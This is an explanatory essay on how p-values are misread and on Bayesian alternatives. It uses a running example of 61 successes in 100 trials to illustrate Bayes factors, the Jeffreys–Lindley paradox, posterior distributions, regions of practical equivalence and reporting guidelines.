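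In the German study *Misinterpretations of Significance*, Haller and Krauss (2002) gave psychologists and students Oakes's six statements. Most methodology teachers accepted a false statement, and none of the 44 students judged all six correctly. Of the 39 staff who did not teach statistics, 4 judged all six correctly, according to *Misinterpretations of P-values and statistical tests persists among researchers and professionals*.

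More recent surveys have found much the same. In 2022 Lytsy and colleagues in Sweden asked 169 doctoral students, epidemiologists and statisticians whether a significant result proves a hypothesis and whether it gives the hypothesis's probability. They report that 10.7% of the medical doctoral students and 12.5% of the statisticians and epidemiologists answered both questions correctly. In a 2018 survey of 247 Australian general practitioners, 29% could say what p = 0.05 meant in a drug trial. That question was less clear, because it described the drug as superior without giving a significance level.

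The usual way of teaching p-values is to give the definition and warn against misreading it. Sellke and colleagues call this "an abysmal failure". Falk and Greenbaum think the misreading survives partly because the reasoning looks like modus tollens and because the word "significance" is ambiguous. Researchers also want some way to rule out chance, and their profession pressures them to use the tests.

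A teacher could try to correct the mistake by explaining why the argument isn't modus tollens, or by teaching Bayes' theorem. The first lesson shows students that the inference is invalid, but they need the second to see how the prior and the power affect the probability of the null hypothesis. Kalinowski and colleagues compared the two lessons in an experiment with 120 Australian undergraduates, published in *Methodology* in 2008. Lytsy and colleagues list the study among those in which students took p-values for probabilities of hypotheses, significance for proof, and a significant result for a guarantee of replication.

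## What does a Bayes factor offer in place of rejection?

A p-value leaves out how probable the data would be if the null were false. A *Bayes factor* includes this by dividing the probability of the data under one hypothesis by their probability under another. Etz and Wagenmakers trace its modern use mainly to Harold Jeffreys, who wanted a test that could support a scientific law as well as count against it.

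Write H1 for the alternative to the null. Bayes' theorem gives a posterior probability for H1 and another for H0, and dividing one by the other cancels the overall probability of the data:

P(H1 | D) / P(H0 | D) = [P(D | H1) / P(D | H0)] × [P(H1) / P(H0)]

The posterior odds are the Bayes factor multiplied by the prior odds. Two readers who disagree about how plausible the null was can each multiply their own prior odds by the same Bayes factor.

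### The 61 successes

The null gives exactly 61 successes in 100 trials a probability of 0.0071. The alternative, that the rate is something other than 0.5, gives them no definite probability until someone says how plausible each other rate is. The simplest choice is a *uniform prior*, which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. The probability of the data under the alternative is then an average over all these rates (θ is the rate):

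P(61 successes | H1) = ∫ C(100, 61) θ^61 (1 − θ)^39 dθ = 1/101

This answer can be derived without calculus. If 101 balls are dropped at random on a line from 0 to 1, the position of the first ball stands for the success rate, and each later ball that lands to its left counts as a success. The first ball is equally likely to be in any of the 101 places from left to right, so every count from 0 to 100 has a probability of 1/101.

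The Bayes factor in favour of the alternative is

(1/101) / 0.0071 = 1.4

With even prior odds, the null has a posterior probability of 1 / (1 + 1.4), or about 0.42, although the p-value is 0.035. A prior probability of 0.9 would fall to 0.87, and one of 0.1 would fall to 0.07. *A Bayesian perspective on severity* (van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, 2022) reproduces a common scale on which a Bayes factor between 1 and 3 is "anecdotal" evidence, 3 to 10 is moderate and 10 to 30 is strong. On that scale, the 61 successes are anecdotal evidence against the null.

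0.42 is far above the lower limits in the previous section because the uniform prior includes many rates that fit the data badly. Only rates between 0.5 and about 0.71 make 61 successes more probable than the null does, and these rates have about a fifth of the prior probability.

### Why this is not probabilistic modus tollens

Sixty-one successes are improbable under both hypotheses, with a probability of 0.007 under the null and 0.010 under the alternative, so the low probability under the null is not by itself evidence against it. Comparing the probabilities under both hypotheses also gives the right answer for the member of Congress, because an American is very unlikely to be in Congress, but a non-American cannot be.

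The ratio can also favour the null. Exactly 50 successes in 100 trials have a probability of 0.080 under the null and 1/101 under the uniform alternative, a ratio of 8 to 1 in favour of the null. Five successes in 10 trials favour the null by only 2.7 to 1. The p-value is 1 in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish an experiment that supports the null from one that is too small to show much.

In *Diagnosing the Misuse of the Bayes Factor in Applied Research*, Tendeiro, Kiers and colleagues (2024) reanalysed a comparison of 110 American undergraduates and 104 other Western adults on a questionnaire about vulnerability to depression. The difference had a p-value of 0.27, which by the usual rule means only that one does not reject the null. The Bayes factor was 3.7 in favour of no difference. A reader who started with even odds should give the null a probability of 0.79, while one who started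 80% confident of a difference should give it 0.48.

These probabilities assume that one of the two hypotheses is true. A Bayes factor shows which of them predicted the data better, but both may have predicted badly.

### The Jeffreys–Lindley paradox

Suppose a much larger experiment gives 5,105 successes in 10,000 trials. This is 2.1 standard errors above the expected 5,000, and the p-value is about 0.04, so a researcher using the usual 0.05 threshold rejects the null.

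Under the null, the probability of exactly 5,105 successes is 0.00088. Under the uniform alternative, every count from 0 to 10,000 has a probability of 1/10,001, or about 0.0001. The Bayes factor is therefore about 8.8 in favour of the null. With even prior odds, the null has a posterior probability of 0.90, even though the result is significant at the 5% level.

Dennis Lindley called this conflict a paradox in 1957, though Jeffreys had described the mathematics in the 1930s. More data make it worse. In a million trials, a result 2.1 standard errors from expectation would favour the null by 88 to 1. *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (2013) explains that if the test statistic stays fixed while the sample grows, the p-value doesn't change, but the Bayes factor for the null increases without limit for almost any prior.

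This happens because the rates that fit the data occupy an ever smaller part of the prior as the number of trials grows. With 10,000 trials, only rates between 0.5 and 0.521 make the result more probable than the null does, and the uniform prior gives them about 2% of its weight. The data favour the best-fitting rate, 0.5105, over the null by 9 to 1, but they also favour the null by 9 to 1 over the alternative that spreads its prior evenly across all rates.

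Jeffreys blamed the fixed threshold, arguing repeatedly that it is a mistake to reject a null at the same number of standard errors whatever the sample size (Wagenmakers and Ly, 2022, *History and nature of the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox*). With 10,000 trials and a uniform prior, the Bayes factor starts to favour the alternative only at about three standard errors, where the p-value is 0.003. On this reading, 5,105 successes were not good evidence against the null.

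Frequentists blame the way the alternative is specified. Mayo, in *Severe Testing*, a paper that the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* accepted in 2025, objects that spreading the prior so widely gives very little weight to the rates that fit best. The researcher then loses control of Type II errors. If the true rate were 0.51, the Bayes factor with a uniform prior would favour the null in about 83% of experiments with 10,000 trials. Mayo's own method would indicate a small departure from 0.5, because the claim "the rate is above 0.5" would pass with a severity of 0.98, while "the rate is above 0.52" would pass with only 0.03.

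*A New Look at Bayesian Testing* (2026) finds no deficiency in either framework, and the arithmetic supports this, since a result can fit the null poorly and fit the alternative even worse. But it matters whether anyone believes the alternative. In an experiment on telepathy, any real effect would probably be tiny, and hardly anybody thinks a success rate of 0.9 is as plausible as 0.51. The 9 to 1 Bayes factor there mostly counts against an alternative that hardly anybody believed.

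Wijayatunga (2025), in *Resolving Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, attributes the paradox to using an exact null instead of a small range of acceptable values. Using a range resolves it if the range is wide enough. If any rate from 0.48 to 0.52 is acceptable, 5,105 successes give no reason to reject the null by either method. But *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) points out that the paradox remains when the null's probability is spread over a very narrow interval, and Wagenmakers and Ly show that it doesn't depend on giving a single point any probability.

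### How far the prior can move the answer

In many experiments a researcher would expect any departure from 0.5 to be modest. Suppose the alternative's prior is a bell curve centred on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, so that about two thirds of its weight lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Lovric (2025), in *The Bayes Factor Reversal Paradox*, gives a formula for priors of this shape. If z is the number of standard errors between the result and the null, the Bayes factor in favour of the null is

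√(1 + k) × exp[−(z²/2) × k/(1 + k)]

Here k is the number of observations times the prior variance, divided by the variance of one observation. One trial at a rate of 0.5 has a variance of 0.25, so for 100 trials k = 100 × 0.01 / 0.25 = 4. With z = 2.2, the formula gives a Bayes factor of 0.32, and its inverse is a factor of 3.1 in favour of the alternative.

| Prior under the alternative | 61 successes in 100 | 5,105 successes in 10,000 |
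|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 for the alternative | 8.8 to 1 for the null |
| Bell curve, standard deviation 0.1 | 3.1 to 1 for the alternative | 2.2 to 1 for the null |

The narrower prior lowers the null's probability after 61 successes from 0.42 to 0.24, again with even prior odds. Narrowing the prior doesn't change which hypothesis is favoured here, but Lovric proves that for normally distributed measurements with a known variance, some choice of width will reverse any result significant at the 0.05 level. In his example, 50 observations with a mean two standard errors from zero favour the alternative by 1.2 to 1 under one reasonable prior and the null by 1.5 to 1 under another. With 5,000 observations and a p-value of 0.05, the Bayes factor for the null ranges from 0.62 to 20.7, a 33-fold difference. Lovric notes that everyone computes the same p-value, and he concludes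 that Bayes factors may be less suitable as a default measure of evidence than their advocates have argued.

The large study is more troubling than the 50-observation example, where both Bayes factors are close to 1 and neither analyst has learned much. Lovric's formula also shows that a researcher can turn a borderline result into strong evidence for the null by choosing a wide prior of this kind, but can't turn it into strong evidence for an effect by adjusting the width. For a fixed z above 1, the width most favourable to the alternative is the one for which k = z² − 1, and for z = 1.96 it gives only 2.1 to 1. (For the 61 successes, the bell curve above is already almost the most favourable.) In the limit, an *improper* prior, which spreads its weight evenly over an infinite range, would favour the null whatever the data. *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* treats this difficulty as a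 lesson for Bayesians, separate from their dispute with frequentists.

Van Dongen and colleagues reply that dependence on the prior is a virtue, because the prior expresses what the theory predicts, and choosing it makes researchers think about that in advance. This reply is good when a theory does predict effects of a certain size, but much weaker when researchers use the software's default prior. Mayo notes that Robert Kass, who co-wrote a leading paper on Bayes factors, later rejected them because they depend so heavily on the prior even in large samples. Researchers can at least recalculate with several priors and report the range. In the depression example, the evidence for the null stayed between about 3 to 1 and 7 to 1 as Tendeiro and colleagues tripled the width of the prior.

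### Does the exact null get an unfair advantage?

Bayesian tests usually give half the prior probability to a null hypothesis that specifies a single value, such as a rate of exactly 0.5, and spread the other half over all other values. Mayo quotes the statisticians Casella and Berger, who in 1987 called this "biasing the prior in favor of" the null as much as possible. She thinks the often-praised ability of Bayes factors to support a null comes from this high prior.

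That is true of the posterior probability but not quite of the Bayes factor. The 5,105 successes favour the null by 8.8 to 1 whether its prior probability is a half or one in a hundred. With the second prior, its posterior probability is still only 0.08. Anyone who thinks an exact null is never true can give it a prior of zero, which no Bayes factor will change.

Jeffreys gave one exact value its own prior probability so that data could make a precise law credible. If a researcher instead spreads all her probability smoothly over the possible rates, each exact rate has a probability of zero, and no amount of data can change that. Edwards, Lindman and Savage, who were Bayesians, wrote that a test of an exact null is unlikely to be appropriate unless the null deserves special credence to begin with. So a researcher who routinely gives the null a prior probability of one half because the software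 does has not justified using the test.

### Stopping when the data look good

Suppose the researcher in the running example had planned to continue until the 39th failure, and that failure came on the 100th trial. The data are the same, but the set of results "at least as extreme" is different, and the one-sided p-value falls from 0.018 to 0.013. The Bayes factor stays at 1.4 because, under either plan, the probability of the data at a rate θ is θ^61 (1 − θ)^39 times a constant, and the constant cancels when the probability under one hypothesis is divided by the probability under the other.

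This follows from the *likelihood principle*, which holds that the likelihoods contain all the evidence the observed data provide about the hypotheses. Many Bayesians think it absurd that a researcher's private intentions should alter what the data show, but Mayo thinks it dangerous to ignore those intentions. A researcher who tests after every observation and stops at the first p-value below 0.05 is certain to reject a true null eventually. Mayo argues that someone who ignores the stopping rule can likewise always find strong Bayes factor evidence against a true null.

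Her calculation compares the null with whichever value fits the data best at the moment of stopping. Suppose instead that a researcher uses a Bayes factor with a prior fixed in advance, and plans to stop as soon as it reaches 10 in favour of the alternative. Every sequence of results that would make her stop is at least 10 times as probable under the alternative as under the null. The probabilities of these sequences add up to at most 1 under the alternative, so they add up to at most 1/10 under the null. If the null is true, she therefore has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching that threshold, however long she continues.

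Mayo mentions this bound but says it covers only two exact hypotheses chosen beforehand, not composite ones. It also holds when an exact null is tested against a composite alternative, because averaging over a prior fixed in advance gives the alternative one definite probability for each sequence, which is all the argument requires. But the protection is modest. If the researcher stops at a Bayes factor of 3, which is moderate evidence on the scale, she could still be wrong in up to a third of the cases in which the null is true. The bound also doesn't limit how often she will find evidence for the null when the true rate is, say, 0.51.

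The bound also fails if she chooses the hypothesis after seeing the data. Mayo's example is a drug trial that finds no benefit, after which the investigator searches through ages, sexes and medical conditions until some subgroup seems to have improved. The Bayes factor for that subgroup may be large. A Bayesian can answer that such a hypothesis deserves a low prior. Mayo replies that the problem is the search, which would probably have turned up something even if the drug did nothing, rather than how believable the hypothesis is. A reader who knows about all the subgroups can include them in the analysis, but one who sees only the selected subgroup cannot, because its Bayes factor doesn't show that there was a search.

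### Can a Bayesian test be severe?

Mayo's paper is a reply to van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, who argue that Bayesians can value severe tests without becoming frequentists. They concede that a Bayes factor does not depend on how severe the test was. In their account, severity is a matter of how researchers choose hypotheses and design the experiment.

An invented example compares two treatments for traumatised veterans. A vague hypothesis puts one success rate below 0.5 and the other above it. A specific one puts the rates between 0.2 and 0.3 and between 0.7 and 0.8. The example tests each hypothesis against a model that allows any pair of rates, using data in which exactly a quarter of one group and three quarters of the other recover. With 20 patients in each group, the Bayes factor is 3.9 for the vague hypothesis and 16.5 for the specific one. With only 4 patients in each group,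 the specific hypothesis still gets 4.4, more than the vague one gets with 20. The Bayes factor would have counted heavily against the specific hypothesis if the data had fallen elsewhere. Popper's idea that a risky prediction earns more credit when it succeeds therefore follows from the arithmetic.

They also recommend calculating how often an experiment will produce misleading evidence before running it. With 36 people in each of two groups and a true difference of 0.4 standard deviations, a standard Bayesian test gives misleading evidence for the null 9.6% of the time and is inconclusive 55% of the time. With 190 people per group, the chance of misleading evidence for the null falls to 0.2%.

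Mayo's reply is strongest against van Dongen and colleagues' summary, which says that there is evidence for a claim if and only if the Bayes factor is high enough and the probability of misleading evidence for the claim was low. The second condition depends on results that did not occur, and the likelihood principle makes those irrelevant once the data are in. Mayo is right that they can't hold both the second condition and the likelihood principle. They could keep the condition as advice about planning, as most of their paper does, but then it can't be part of what makes the data evidence.

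She also objects to comparing specific hypotheses that leave out other possibilities. In the running example, 61 successes are 67 times as probable at a rate of 0.75 as at 0.4. On the usual scale this is very strong evidence for 0.75, even though the same result is 10 times as probable at 0.5 as at 0.75. The objection applies to the sharply contrasting hypotheses that van Dongen and colleagues recommend, but not to a test of 0.5 against every other rate.

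Their main complaint about Mayo's severity concerns her example of an accident at a water plant, where a leaking cooling system discharges water with a measured mean temperature of 152 degrees Fahrenheit and a standard error of 1 degree. The claim that the true mean is above 153, the emergency threshold, has a severity of only 0.16 whether the water is normally at 150 degrees or at 100. They find it absurd that the normal temperature makes no difference. Mayo answers that if the mean were exactly 153, a reading higher than 152 would occur 84% of the time, so the reading is poor evidence that the mean is above 153. Her argument is stronger. A reading 52 degrees above normal may well justify an alarm, but it doesn't show that the water has passed 153. Mayo recommends that researchers who report Bayes factors also report how severely the data have tested their claims.

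### Old mistakes with a new number

Tendeiro and colleagues examined 167 articles, mostly in psychology, that used Bayes factors. In 20.4%, the researchers interpreted a Bayes factor as posterior odds, for example by writing that one hypothesis was three to four times more likely than the other. In 13.2%, they defined it as posterior odds. This mistake reverses the conditional probability, as does reading a p-value as the probability of the null. The mistake is harmless only if the prior odds are even, and these researchers hadn't said they were.

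Only 5.4% of the articles turned the Bayes factor into a new significance threshold in the plainest way, by relying on cut-offs such as "above 3" without interpreting the number itself. But 35.3% used a Bayes factor to declare that an effect was present or absent, which a single Bayes factor cannot establish. In 29.9%, readers could not tell which priors the researchers had used, and only 15.6% mentioned checking how much the result depended on the priors.

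At least one fault appeared in 89.2% of the articles, but that figure mixes serious errors with loose wording. The most frequent fault, in 62.3% of articles, was to report evidence "for the null" without saying which alternative it was compared with, though some of those researchers surely knew. The counts also depend on the reviewers' judgment. An earlier review by Wong, Kiers and Tendeiro (2022), *On the Potential Mismatch Between the Function of the Bayes Factor and Researchers' Expectations*, covered 73 articles and found that 21.9% (16) took a Bayes factor near 1 as support for no effect. The later review included all 73 but found this mistake in only 3.6% (six) of its 167 articles, so the reviewers must have applied a stricter standard for counting it. The two reviews agree much better on how often articles read Bayes factors as posterior odds (17.8% and 20.4%).

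Tendeiro and colleagues suspect that introductory texts are partly to blame. Many of them criticise the p-value for conditioning on the hypothesis instead of the data, and present Bayesian statistics as the solution. Posterior probabilities do condition on the data, but a Bayes factor, like a p-value, is calculated from probabilities of data given hypotheses.

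## What does reporting a whole posterior distribution preserve?

A Bayes factor reduces a comparison of two hypotheses to one number. Many Bayesians prefer to estimate how large the effect is. They start with a prior over all possible success rates, update it with the data, and report the whole posterior distribution, rather than testing whether the rate is exactly 0.5. The posterior shows how plausible each rate remains, which readers cannot learn from the p-value of 0.035 or the Bayes factor of 1.4.

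### The posterior for the 61 successes

Suppose again that every rate θ from 0 to 1 is equally plausible beforehand. The prior density is then 1 everywhere, and by Bayes' theorem the posterior density is proportional to θ^61 (1 − θ)^39. The area under a probability density must be 1. The integral used for the Bayes factor showed that the area under C(100, 61) θ^61 (1 − θ)^39 is 1/101, so multiplying by 101 gives the posterior:

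p(θ | 61 successes) = 101 × C(100, 61) × θ^61 (1 − θ)^39

Statisticians call this curve Beta(62, 40). A Beta(a, b) distribution has a density proportional to θ^(a − 1) (1 − θ)^(b − 1) and a mean of a/(a + b). The uniform prior is Beta(1, 1). Each success adds 1 to a, and each failure adds 1 to b.

The posterior mean is 62/102, or 0.61. The 95% credible interval, with 2.5% of the probability on either side of it, runs from about 0.51 to 0.70. Other probabilities are areas under the same curve:

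| Claim about the success rate | Posterior probability |
|---|---|
| above 0.5 | 0.99 |
| above 0.55 | 0.88 |
| above 0.6 | 0.57 |
| above 0.65 | 0.19 |
| between 0.45 and 0.55 | 0.12 |

The first four figures are within about 0.03 of the severities that Mayo and Spanos's method gives for the same claims. They are close because, with a uniform prior, the posterior probability always falls between the severity that leaves out the observed count and the one that includes it. A different prior would change the posterior probabilities but not the severities.

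The one-sided p-value, 0.018, is also close to 0.014, the posterior probability that the rate is 0.5 or lower. Someone who misread that p-value as the probability of the hypothesis would be nearly right if they had this prior.

### Why 0.99 and 0.42 do not contradict each other

With even prior odds on an exact null, the same 61 successes gave a probability of 0.42 that the rate is exactly 0.5. Under a different prior, they can also give a probability of 0.99 that the rate is above 0.5.

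The two figures come from different priors. The uniform prior assigns zero probability to a rate of exactly 0.5, so the 0.99 concerns which side of 0.5 the rate is on and is not evidence that the rate differs from 0.5.

The prior behind the 0.42 puts half its probability on a rate of exactly 0.5 and spreads the other half evenly over the other rates. The resulting posterior gives a probability of 0.42 to a rate of exactly 0.5, 0.57 to a higher rate and 0.01 to a lower one. About 99% of the probability on rates other than 0.5 is therefore on higher rates. In both analyses, if the rate differs from 0.5, it is almost certainly higher.

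Which one to report depends on whether the null could be exactly true. That is a serious possibility in an experiment on telepathy, where a headline figure of 0.99 would badly mislead readers, but not in a comparison of two established teaching methods.

### Effects too small to matter

A *region of practical equivalence* is a range of effects judged too small to matter, such as the difference between a success rate of 0.5 and one of 0.5001. In *Bayesian Analysis Reporting Guidelines*, Kruschke (2021) says researchers should set the region's limits on practical and theoretical grounds before they see the results.

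Suppose the researcher decided beforehand to treat any rate between 0.45 and 0.55 as practically 0.5. The uniform prior gave this region a probability of 0.10, and the posterior gives it 0.12. So a result significant at the 5% level has slightly raised the probability that the rate is practically 0.5. The data favor a rate of 0.6 over exactly 0.5, but they count far more heavily against the very high and very low rates that the prior allowed than against 0.5.

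Under one common rule, the researcher rejects the null value if the whole 95% credible interval is outside the region, accepts it for practical purposes if the whole interval is inside, and otherwise withholds judgement. Here the interval from 0.51 to 0.70 is partly inside the region, so she withholds judgement. If she had chosen a region from 0.49 to 0.51, she would have rejected 0.5, because the interval's lower end is 0.512 before rounding. The choice of region can change the conclusion, so Kruschke asks researchers to justify it.

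Unlike NHST, the rule can accept a null value, but doing so takes a lot of data. Exactly 50 successes in 100 trials would give an interval from 0.40 to 0.60, which is wider than the region. Even if exactly half the trials were successes, she would need nearly 400 trials to accept a rate of 0.5.

The larger experiment, with 5,105 successes in 10,000 trials, has a posterior interval from 0.501 to 0.520. The probability that the rate is above 0.5 is 0.98, yet the whole interval is inside the region from 0.45 to 0.55. The significance test rejected the null for these data, while the Bayes factor with a uniform prior favoured it. The posterior shows that the rate probably differs from 0.5, but only by a tiny amount.

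### Wrong direction, wrong size

The statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin proposed in 2014 that researchers worry less about Type I errors and more about errors of sign and magnitude. A significant estimate has an *error of sign* if it points in the wrong direction and an *error of magnitude* if it exaggerates the effect.

Both are common when a study is too small to detect an effect reliably. Suppose the true rate is 0.52. A test on 100 trials rejects a rate of 0.5 only about 5% of the time, and roughly one in eight of those rejections comes from 39 or fewer successes, which suggests a rate *below* 0.5. Every significant result also overstates the size of the effect at least fivefold, because the observed rate must be at least 0.11 away from 0.5 to be significant, and the true rate is only 0.02 away.

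These problems are milder in a better-powered study. If the true rate is 0.6, the significant results average about 64 successes, so they overstate the departure by about 40%, and almost none are in the wrong direction.

In a small study, any statistically significant effect will look large, even if the true effect is small. This undermines the common advice to check for significance first and then ask whether the effect is large enough to matter. Reporting a posterior distribution does not solve the problem by itself, because a researcher who uses a uniform prior and publishes only her significant results will still publish exaggerated estimates. She can reduce the exaggeration by publishing all her results, or by using a prior that reflects how small the effects in her field usually are.

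### How much the prior matters

The table shows what three priors make of the 61 successes. The two bell curves are centred on 0.5.

| Prior | Posterior mean | 95% credible interval | Probability of a rate above 0.5 | Probability of a rate from 0.45 to 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.61 | 0.51 to 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.12 |
| Bell curve, standard deviation 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.50 to 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.19 |
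| Bell curve, standard deviation 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.48 to 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.97 |

Moving from the first prior to the second raised the Bayes factor from 1.4 to 3.1 but hardly changed the estimate. Kruschke notes that this is typical. A prior's exact width makes little difference to an estimate as long as the prior is broad compared with the posterior, but a Bayes factor can be very sensitive to it.

The third prior leads to a different conclusion. Someone who has seen many such experiments, nearly all with rates within a few hundredths of 0.5, should conclude that this rate is probably also close to 0.5, and that there is a 21% chance it is 0.5 or lower. That 21% is the probability that this particular result has the error of sign discussed earlier.

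One check Kruschke recommends is a *prior predictive check*, in which the researcher simulates data from the prior and asks whether they resemble what she would expect. Under the uniform prior, 95 successes are as probable as 50, so if 95 would astonish her, that prior does not express what she believes. The narrowest prior would produce a count at least as far from 50 as the observed 61 only about 5% of the time, so the data fit that prior somewhat poorly.

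A *sensitivity analysis* repeats the calculation with other reasonable priors, as in the table. Researchers seldom do this. Kruschke cites a review of 99 applied Bayesian articles in which 87.9% had no sensitivity analysis and more than half did not fully specify the prior. In another review, of 70 epidemiological articles, 33 did not state the prior at all.

### Keeping belief apart from decisions

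A posterior describes what is probably true. Deciding how to act also depends on the consequences of being wrong, and Kruschke insists on keeping that decision separate from the posterior. Researchers may agree completely on the posterior and still want different thresholds for action.

Suppose a clinic should adopt a procedure only if its success rate is above 0.5. With the uniform prior, the expected loss is 0.014 × L1 from adopting it and 0.986 × L2 from passing it up, where L1 is the loss from adopting it wrongly and L2 is the loss from wrongly passing it up. The clinic should therefore adopt the procedure unless L1 is more than about 70 times L2. If the procedure is worth its price only at a rate above 0.55, that ratio falls to between 7 and 8.

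Using a significance level of 0.05 also implies some view of these losses, but the view is unstated and is the same for every problem. Kruschke concedes that behavioural researchers rarely specify losses. Often they don't need to, because they have no decision to make. He suggests asking first whether a declaration of significance serves any purpose beyond ritual.

### Writing the result down

A results section might contain this sentence:

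> The success rate was significantly higher than chance (p = 0.035), which confirms the effect.

Readers learn nothing from it about the size of the effect or the uncertainty, and "confirms" goes beyond anything the test can establish. A better version would be:

There were 61 successes in 100 trials. With a uniform prior, the success rate has a posterior mean of 0.61 and a 95% credible interval from 0.51 to 0.70. The probability that the rate is above 0.5 is 0.99, and the probability that it is between 0.45 and 0.55, too close to 0.5 to matter, is 0.12. With a prior under which the rate typically differs from 0.5 by only about 0.02, the posterior mean is 0.52 and the probability of a rate above 0.5 is 0.79.

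This is longer, and a paper with forty results could not treat each one this way in its main text. Kruschke allows authors to put much of the detail in supplementary files. His guidelines have six steps:

1. Explain the model, and state and justify the prior.
2. Report how the software computed the posterior and whether the computation was reliable.
3. Describe the posterior, after checking that the model can reproduce the important features of the data.
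4. Report any decisions separately, with their thresholds, and always give the estimate as well.
5. Show how the results change with other priors.
6. Publish the data and code in a form that runs on someone else's computer.

The second step hardly matters for the running example, because its posterior has an exact formula. Most models have no such formula, so software approximates the posterior with a long random walk that spends more time where the probability is higher. A walk can get stuck or stop too early, so researchers run several and check that they agree. Kruschke recommends the equivalent of at least 10,000 independent steps for stable interval limits.

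The check in the third step can reveal errors that don't show up in the posterior. Beta(62, 40) assumes independent trials with a constant success rate. If the 61 successes came in three long streaks, data simulated from the model would almost never look like the real data, and the interval from 0.51 to 0.70 would be too narrow.

Kruschke recommends, unusually, that researchers who also report a Bayes factor state what prior probability the null would need for its posterior probability to reach their threshold. With the Bayes factor of 1.4, the null's probability falls to 0.05 only if it started below about 0.07, so few readers would mistake the result for a refutation.

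Kruschke acknowledges that the guidelines do not prevent selective reporting; they assume that researchers report all their relevant data and analyses. If the 61 successes were the best of twenty outcomes and the other nineteen went unreported, the posterior would look the same.

### Confidence intervals and bits

Frequentists can also report a range instead of a verdict. The 95% *confidence interval* for the running data, about 0.51 to 0.71, contains every rate that a test at the 5% level would not reject. Intervals constructed this way contain the true rate in at least 95% of repeated samples, but this does not mean that this particular interval has a 95% probability of containing it.

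The epidemiologist Sander Greenland and others prefer to call a confidence interval a *compatibility interval*, meaning the range of rates that are reasonably compatible with the data, given the model's assumptions. Rates near the middle are more compatible than rates near the ends, and compatibility does not change abruptly at the boundary.

For these data, the compatibility interval is nearly the same as the credible interval from the uniform prior, so treating it as a credible interval does little harm if a uniform prior is reasonable. If the narrowest prior in the table describes the field better, the credible interval is 0.48 to 0.55, and a reader who uses the compatibility interval instead will be far off.

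Greenland also converts p-values into *bits* of information against a hypothesis by taking the negative base-2 logarithm:

s = −log2(p)

A p-value of 0.035 converts to 4.8 bits, about as surprising as getting five heads in a row from a coin supposed to be fair. The conventional threshold of 0.05 is only 4.3 bits, slightly more than four heads in a row, which makes it look much less impressive. A report that tests only a rate of 0.5 would omit that the data also contain 3.9 bits against a rate of 0.7 (two-sided p = 0.068), not much less than they contain against 0.5.

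Converting a p-value to bits makes people less likely to read it as the probability of the null, because 4.8 cannot be a probability. But the bits contain no more information than the p-value. When the man with two urns drew a white ball, he got 5.6 bits against the hypothesis that 2% of the balls were white, even though the draw was strong evidence for that hypothesis over the only alternative.

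### The statisticians' statements

In 2016 the American Statistical Association (ASA) issued its first formal statement on p-values. The ASA said that a p-value can indicate how incompatible the data are with a specified model, but that it does not measure the probability that a hypothesis is true or the size of an effect. It also warned against basing a conclusion only on whether a p-value passes a threshold. Little of this was controversial among statisticians.

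In 2019, Ronald Wasserstein, Allen Schirm and Nicole Lazar went much further in an editorial introducing a special issue of *The American Statistician*, one of the association's journals. They urged researchers to stop using the phrase "statistically significant" and to report p-values as numbers, without dividing them into significant and non-significant.

McShane, Gal and colleagues (2017), in *Abandon Statistical Significance*, objected to using 0.05 as a first filter. Under the usual practice, a result must pass the threshold before anyone considers the earlier evidence, the plausibility of the mechanism, the quality of the data or the costs and benefits. They wanted researchers to weigh the p-value alongside these considerations.

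Some readers took the 2019 editorial for official policy, and the association's president set up a task force in response. In 2021 the task force published a statement defending p-values and significance tests. It said they make conclusions more rigorous when researchers apply and interpret them properly. The task force accepted thresholds where someone has to act, and recommended that researchers choose them to suit the problem.

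Mayo and the statistician David Hand objected to the editorial in 2022. They argued that anyone who claims to have tested a hypothesis must be able to specify results that would not count as evidence for it. Without thresholds, they thought, researchers could more easily search the data for a favourable result, and others would find it harder to object.

This is a good objection to banning every threshold, but it doesn't show that the threshold has to be a p-value of 0.05 or that a published result needs the label "significant". A researcher who fixes a region of practical equivalence and a decision rule in advance has also specified which results will not count in her favour, and she can still report the whole posterior.

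### Do readers still see only "effect" and "no effect"?

In *Blinding Us to the Obvious?*, McShane and Gal (2016) surveyed researchers, including some who had published in leading medical and economics journals and members of the editorial board of *Psychological Science*. One question described two groups of patients who had lived an average of 8.2 and 7.5 months after diagnosis, and asked which group had lived longer on average, considering only the patients in the study. Answering requires no inference, since 8.2 is larger than 7.5. But when the question mentioned a p-value of 0.27, many respondents no longer chose the group that had averaged 8.2 months.

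One could call this a trick question, because respondents may have assumed that nobody would ask them to compare two numbers. McShane and Gal answered that judging whether 0.27 is below 0.05 is just as trivial. They thought the question should expose the effect of an irrelevant p-value. *Statistical Significance and the Dichotomization of Evidence* (McShane and Gal, 2017) reported that statisticians made similar errors, so the habit can't simply be due to a lack of training.

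Helske, Helske and colleagues (2020), in *Can visualization alleviate dichotomous thinking?*, tested whether a better picture of a result could reduce the "cliff", the drop in readers' confidence between p = 0.04 and p = 0.06. They asked 113 researchers to look at made-up results about a drug and say how confident they were that it had an effect. Each person saw results with p-values from 0.001 to 0.8 in four formats: text with a p-value, an ordinary confidence interval, an interval whose colour fades beyond its 95% limits, and a "violin" that is also widest at the values most compatible with the data.

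| Format | Average drop in confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| Text with a p-value | 0.19 |
| Ordinary confidence interval | 0.23 |
| Fading interval | 0.10 |
| Violin | 0.13 |

The ordinary interval, which reformers often recommend as a remedy, did no better than the p-value and probably somewhat worse. The cliff was roughly half as large with the other two pictures as with the interval. Researchers in statistics and machine learning had the largest cliffs of any group.

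In a second experiment, 37 people compared two groups. The drops were much smaller, between 0.01 and 0.07, with no clear cliff. Helske and colleagues could not tell whether the task or the small sample explained the difference. They expect the cliff to be larger among researchers in general, because many of their volunteers had strong views against dichotomous thinking.

The violin plot looks just like a posterior distribution, and Helske and colleagues worry that readers will interpret its width as a probability, which a confidence interval cannot provide. That interpretation would be correct for a real posterior. But the experiments did not test posteriors, so they don't show that Bayesian reports would make readers less inclined to divide results into two categories.

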